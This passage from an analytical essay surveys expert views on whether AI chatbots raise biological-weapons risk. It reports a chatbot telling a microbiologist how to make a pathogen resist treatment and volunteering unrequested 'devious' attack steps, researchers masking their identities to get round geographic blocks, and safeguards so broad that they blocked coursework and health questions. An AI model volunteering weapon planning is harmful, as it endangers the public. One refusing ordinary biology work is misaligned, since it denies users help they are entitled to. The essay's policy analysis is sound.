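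The criticism is vaguer and doesn't name any organisation. An editor's introduction to Olvera's essay suggests that "some parts of the AI safety community" may overestimate the threat for now. The blog post *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* praises Denmark's new national assessment of man-made biological threats as more holistic on AI than what "alignment circles" usually produce.

In Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji dismissed a study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy, which had suggested that chatbots could greatly speed up the making of bioweapons. She said anyone could find the same material on Google. That was a fair complaint about studies that had no comparison group using only the internet. But Raji studies how AI harms marginalised communities and is not a biosecurity expert.

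### Experts who share the concern

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, worries mostly about what government has failed to do. In September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons, he credited the company with catching and publishing them. The bad news, he said, was that "those efforts were voluntary" (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). No US policy requires anyone to check advanced AI models for biological risks to national security.

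Inglesby also told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have set up such a review, and Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill. He and the group therefore want much the same thing, although he was talking about the government's job, not any nonprofit's work.

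Kevin Esvelt is a less independent source, because he co-founded SecureBio. He has spent years testing chatbots, and told the New York Times that some had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, according to a summary by SFist. *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), his slides for a California Assembly committee, lists his work on gene drives under the heading "Personal history/bias". A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, so he had reason to think about how biology can get out of control well before chatbots.

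Esvelt's view of the Anthropic cases was also more measured than his reputation might suggest. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes him as saying that they were not evidence of an imminent attack. He was worried about AI speeding up advanced biology in a country that also has foreign supply chains for medicines, declining trust in its health institutions and growing scepticism about vaccines.

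Experts most broadly support keeping some information away from models. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers backed a proposal in *Science* to restrict a narrow set of new and sensitive pathogen data, much as governments already restrict health records. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author, explained that some developers had voluntarily left virology out of their training data, but that anyone could train a model further on whatever remained public, as Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports. The proposal applies EleutherAI's idea at an earlier stage, to the public database rather than the developer's training set.

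Pannu was worried about models trained on genetic sequences, though, not ChatGPT or Claude. NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks* likewise describes a sophisticated attacker who uses biological design tools to make something worse than anything in nature. Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, is particularly concerned about people who already have some expertise.

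WMDP and the VCT both test language models, and many of the nonprofits' warnings are about beginners. A biosecurity expert can agree that AI is dangerous and still think these groups are testing the wrong kind of model and focusing on the wrong kind of attacker.

### Relman's position

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, thinks that scientists have not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, and that science and government are unprepared anyway. Preparing for a threat takes years, and waiting for scientists to agree on its size would use up that time.

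Relman takes an intermediate position, but he is still concerned. According to SFist's summary, a chatbot he was testing told him how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and identified a weakness in a large transit system. It also gave steps he had not asked for, with what he called a "level of deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling". The company later added safeguards, which Relman thought were inadequate.

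As an expert, Relman can recognise a plausible plan, but his reaction to one doesn't show that anybody could carry it out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Still, a microbiologist of his standing is hard to fool with jargon, and he was judging how the whole plan fitted together, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure.

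Relman also told the Financial Times, in the report that The Irish Times reprinted, that "one screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine for years. On that reasoning, even a botched attack with few victims would do great harm, which is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on forecasts of millions of deaths.

### Is written knowledge the main barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who collected oral histories from people in cold-war weapons programmes, makes the most developed case against the nonprofits' approach. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* points out that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology, from DNA synthesis to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, to let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks the AI warnings repeat that mistake.

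Her main example is Soviet anthrax. An institute in Russia designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make it work, and production took five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took another three years of testing. Even then, the result differed from the original. If professionals with instructions, samples and state support needed this much help, a beginner with a chatbot looks unlikely to succeed.

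Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that most people define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that somebody could write down with enough effort. She describes three other forms:

- Personal knowledge comes from years of practice, and some of it is unconscious. It passes between people who work side by side, often without either of them noticing.
- Communal knowledge belongs to a team. No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.
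- Organisational knowledge lies in how a place arranges its work. Secret programmes are bad at building it, because the need to avoid detection gets in the way of learning.

On this view, a test such as the VCT can measure only the tacit knowledge that people can put into words. She also told *Bio hazards* that a user who needs a model's help won't know when the help is bad. Anthropic's own trials partly support her. Its assessors found that Claude Mythos Preview often encouraged experts who proposed unworkable ideas, and one assessor said that some of the steps the model suggested "would actually guarantee failure".

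In the main reply, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. From these they derive "elements of success" for a technical project, which a language model can describe in words.

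The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone. But the work was in chemistry, where Richard Danzig thought a recipe was more useful than in biology. The case is therefore better evidence about chemical misuse, which the nonprofits have done little work on, than about biological misuse.

People who have done the laboratory work may have a better answer. One reader of Olvera's essay, who has handled DNA, thought she made the work sound too delicate. In this reader's experience, ordinary coordination and a basic knowledge of the equipment are enough for most solutions. The bioengineer who wrote the War on the Rocks article grew live poliovirus as a 19-year-old intern and says that tens of thousands of technicians have the necessary skills. The intern had a working laboratory and presumably somebody to ask, which is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's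 point, but an internship is much shorter than the five years at Stepnogorsk.

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker wants. The Soviet factories were producing for an army, and several of the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists, such as scaling up, stabilising and spreading the material, are hardest for a weapon that has to be made in bulk. The nonprofits worry most about viruses that spread from person to person, for which her historical record is a less certain guide. An attack with such a virus might still be hard, and none of the people who think it would be easy has an example.

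Both sides expect the tacit-knowledge barrier to weaken. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots guided by AI would eventually make expertise easier to transfer. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes the middle view that the risks from AI may not be transformative, but that AI could reduce the need for tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated.

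### Does AI take attention from other dangers?

In September 2024, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues warned that debates about AI absorb the attention of senior officials and could lead to "an overly narrow threat focus". Filippa Lentzos was already interested in AI, having co-written the 2022 paper on the experiment with toxic molecules. She and her colleagues welcomed the new money and interest, but they wanted someone, perhaps a scientific advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention, to assess AI in the context of why states and violent groups choose particular weapons.

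Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would help more countries run export controls, because a secret programme loses time when it has to make mismatched equipment from several sources work together. She would also add on-site inspections to the convention, since even an inspection that finds nothing can make a programme stop, move its equipment or destroy stocks. Both measures target organised programmes, including state ones, and work whether or not anyone uses AI.

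Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes weekly about risky research for the group Biosafety Now, thinks the more pressing danger is in laboratories. In *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, he points out that scientists have been altering viruses in worrying ways for 20 years without AI, and that neither institutional review boards nor the convention stopped American universities from adapting bird flu viruses to humans.

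Many of the defences are the same whether or not AI is involved. Experts at the January 2026 meeting organised by the Federation of American Scientists disagreed about timelines but broadly agreed on layers of defence: safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders and other supplies, monitoring, and preparedness for when prevention fails. Preparedness also helps against natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks. The experts also complained that responsibility is scattered across agencies and private companies, a problem that predates AI.

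Anthropic's five cases suggest that attention to AI can even draw attention back to the neglected subjects. Several involved state-backed researchers, and two involved experiments to enhance dangerous viruses, which Wain-Hobson writes about. He was pleased that "for once" a company was flagging such work. In a separate 30-day search, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It judged most to be ordinary civilian science.

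Nobody has shown that these nonprofits caused money or staff to move from natural outbreaks to AI. SFist notes that the Trump administration has cut some biodefence funding and oversight, but there is no sign that an AI-safety group asked for the cuts. The charge that the nonprofits divert resources is more plausible for officials' time, which is limited and which nobody measures.

### Do restrictions hinder legitimate research?

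This complaint grew much stronger in 2026, when Anthropic began passing most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, describes safeguards on Fable 5 so broad that they blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The blogger who praised Denmark's assessment notes that SpliceCraft, a program for designing plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use every day), can no longer use a frontier model.

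Some scientists also worry that medicine could suffer. Brian Hie of Stanford, who used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, told the New York Times that newer versions can generate new toxins as well as proteins that might help fight cancer. An academic quoted in Science, and again by Wain-Hobson, objected that a company like Anthropic can decide for itself that a line of research is too dangerous and "just shut it down".

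The usual answer is trusted access, which means vetting users before giving them more advanced capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes that do this. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI companies could "piggyback" on drug companies' existing rules for handling dangerous material. Pannu similarly argues that legitimate researchers should have access to data, but that nobody should be able to download the most sensitive data anonymously.

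That works well for a drug company but less well for a student, a hobbyist or a small university. The researchers who wrote in Science asked governments to ensure that biosecurity rules do not exclude scientists from poorer institutions or countries. Geographic blocks already exclude some scientists. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the five cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round those blocks to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

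The nonprofits deserve only part of the blame. CAIS and SecureBio recommended withholding expert help with the most dangerous virology methods while letting vetted researchers keep access. Anthropic went much further by diverting most questions about two whole sciences, possibly because its filters can't yet reliably tell dangerous questions from homework questions. But groups that campaign for safeguards should expect companies to apply them crudely, and could do more to object when that happens.

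### Did a few funders gain too much influence?

Bordelon reported in 2023 that money linked to effective altruism, mostly from Open Philanthropy, had paid for AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A biosecurity researcher in Washington called this "an epic infiltration", but declined to be named because they feared the funders' reaction. Another anonymous researcher, who works on AI and biosecurity, complained that the debate had "skipped entirely" over research into whether there is a risk.

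Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, spoke under her own name and called effective altruism a "cult". She said that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, superiors pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic in order to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that the funder had never paid it to study existential risks. Both accounts could be accurate, since a centre can sincerely hold a view and also stress it in grant applications.

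RAND is the most important example. It received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for AI and biosecurity, and Bordelon says it played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had long-standing ties to effective altruism and sat until the end of 2023 on a trust that helps govern Anthropic. CAIS then cited the order as its reason for building WMDP. So the official demand for such a test was not wholly independent of the AI-safety groups and their funders, although a grant to RAND doesn't show that the funder shaped the order's text.

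Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that its work on pandemics had also been "derided as speculative" until COVID-19 arrived. He said there was "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI and that his organisation did not want to hide it. This is a reasonable defence of funding unproven concerns, but it doesn't address whether one funder should pay for so much of the discussion.

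Open Philanthropy's defence of the fellowships is weaker. A spokesman said, in a statement repeated by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement" of the fellows from Horizon, the separate organisation that ran the scheme. But Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page invited applications for its own programme, which offered training, mentorship and help finding a host office in Congress or the executive branch. Horizon's founders began as consultants to Open Philanthropy, so they may have done that work for it, but a reader of the page would have thought Open Philanthropy was running the programme.

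The influence is well documented, but the claim that it changed what experts believe rests largely on anonymous sources whose accounts nobody can check. These sources fear losing grants, which also makes a biosecurity expert's silence about an AI-safety nonprofit harder to interpret. It could reflect indifference, approval or caution.

At least one sceptical organisation later joined a campaign on the same subject. In 2023 Zach Graves, executive director of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Bordelon that longtermist ideas lead people to put "a lot of weight on very unlikely existential risks". In June 2026 his foundation helped organise the open letter on DNA screening, which it could do without accepting any claim about existential risk.

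### Virologists and chemical-weapons specialists

Working virologists have said surprisingly little. Wain-Hobson noticed this after Anthropic's disclosure, in which three of the five cases involved viruses. He thought that, among those who did speak, people from security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down.

Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, thought scientists could have done everything in the five cases without AI. But he also thought AI made the methods accessible to more people, and that the risk of it finding new ways to make viruses more virulent was "very real". Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic research, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Scientists often study mutations that already exist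 in nature, and can do so in a harmless stand-in for the virus.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, discussed with Gounder how the researchers had hidden their identities. He said the concealment might point to a secret weapons programme or just mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. He would want to see publication records, funding and other evidence before deciding. Wain-Hobson is therefore unfair to Koblentz when he objects that none of the people interviewed mentioned the concealment.

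All of these scientists were judging trained researchers, some with state backing, so their comments have little bearing on the nonprofits' warning about beginners. The virologists who helped build the VCT may be the most relevant to that warning. Almost all of them expected that a model that could match them would make them much more productive, but they were predicting the effect on their own work, not on what beginners could do.

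Chemical-weapons specialists are nearly absent from the published debate. The nonprofits have done little work on chemistry, so these specialists have had little to react to.

### What surveys of experts show

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, not necessarily biologists, in September 2026. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The respondents worried more about pandemic-capable biology than chemical attacks.

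A 2025 forecasting study, the one by Williams, Righetti and colleagues on GovAI's site, did ask biosecurity experts, along with people who have a good record in forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The safeguards would therefore remove

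(1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25 = 0.68

or about two-thirds of the risk. That is strong support for the kind of measures the nonprofits want, but only in a hypothetical future.

The same experts expected some worrying capabilities to take until 2030, but models achieved one of these within months by matching a group of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The experts had underestimated how fast models would improve on tests, which is a reason to treat anyone's reassurance, including theirs, with care.

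Neither survey shows what ordinary virologists think. The post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that most existing surveys are too poor to support conclusions, and calls for a poll of a wide range of virologists and biosecurity experts, not just those who are already worried. It adds that Coefficient Giving has spent over $290 million on biosecurity, with a special concern for engineered pandemics. A proper survey would cost a tiny fraction of that, and the funder would want to know if most of the field considered its concern fringe.

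### Has expert opinion changed since 2023?

Expert opinion has probably moved towards concern, though nobody seems to have asked the same experts the same question twice. In December 2023, two biosecurity researchers told Bordelon anonymously that they saw little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. The following September, Lentzos and colleagues still called the risk hypothetical, and cited a 2023 British intelligence assessment that compared AI to an extremely junior analyst. In May 2026, *Bio hazards* reported that biosecurity specialists had "grown more fearful in recent months".

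Some experts still doubt that AI adds much biological risk. In September 2026, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy called the net effect of today's chatbots on that risk relatively limited, though he said this could change as developers build models specifically for biology, according to enikos.gr's version of a *New York Times* article. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, the Japanese edition of an MIT Technology Review article by Jessica Hamzelou, mentions quite a few scientists who think existing measures are enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument barely depends on how good the models are, so better test scores were unlikely to change her mind.

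In 2023, critics asked whether there was any risk. Endy, Pannu and Nelson now disagree with the nonprofits mainly about which models matter and whom those models would help.

Better models are the most likely reason some experts changed their minds. The virology scores surprised forecasters, and experts such as Relman could see the improvement when they questioned a chatbot. The Stanford team's AI-designed viruses made specialised biology models harder to ignore, but sceptics could point out that only 16 of the 285 designs were viable and that, according to War on the Rocks, all 16 were at least 92% identical to a known virus. The laboratory evidence on beginners also gave sceptics no reason to change their minds.

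There is less evidence that working with AI-safety groups changed anyone's mind, and no expert named here has credited a joint project with doing so. The collaborations probably mattered indirectly, because one of them, the VCT, produced the scores that companies and forecasters found hardest to dismiss.
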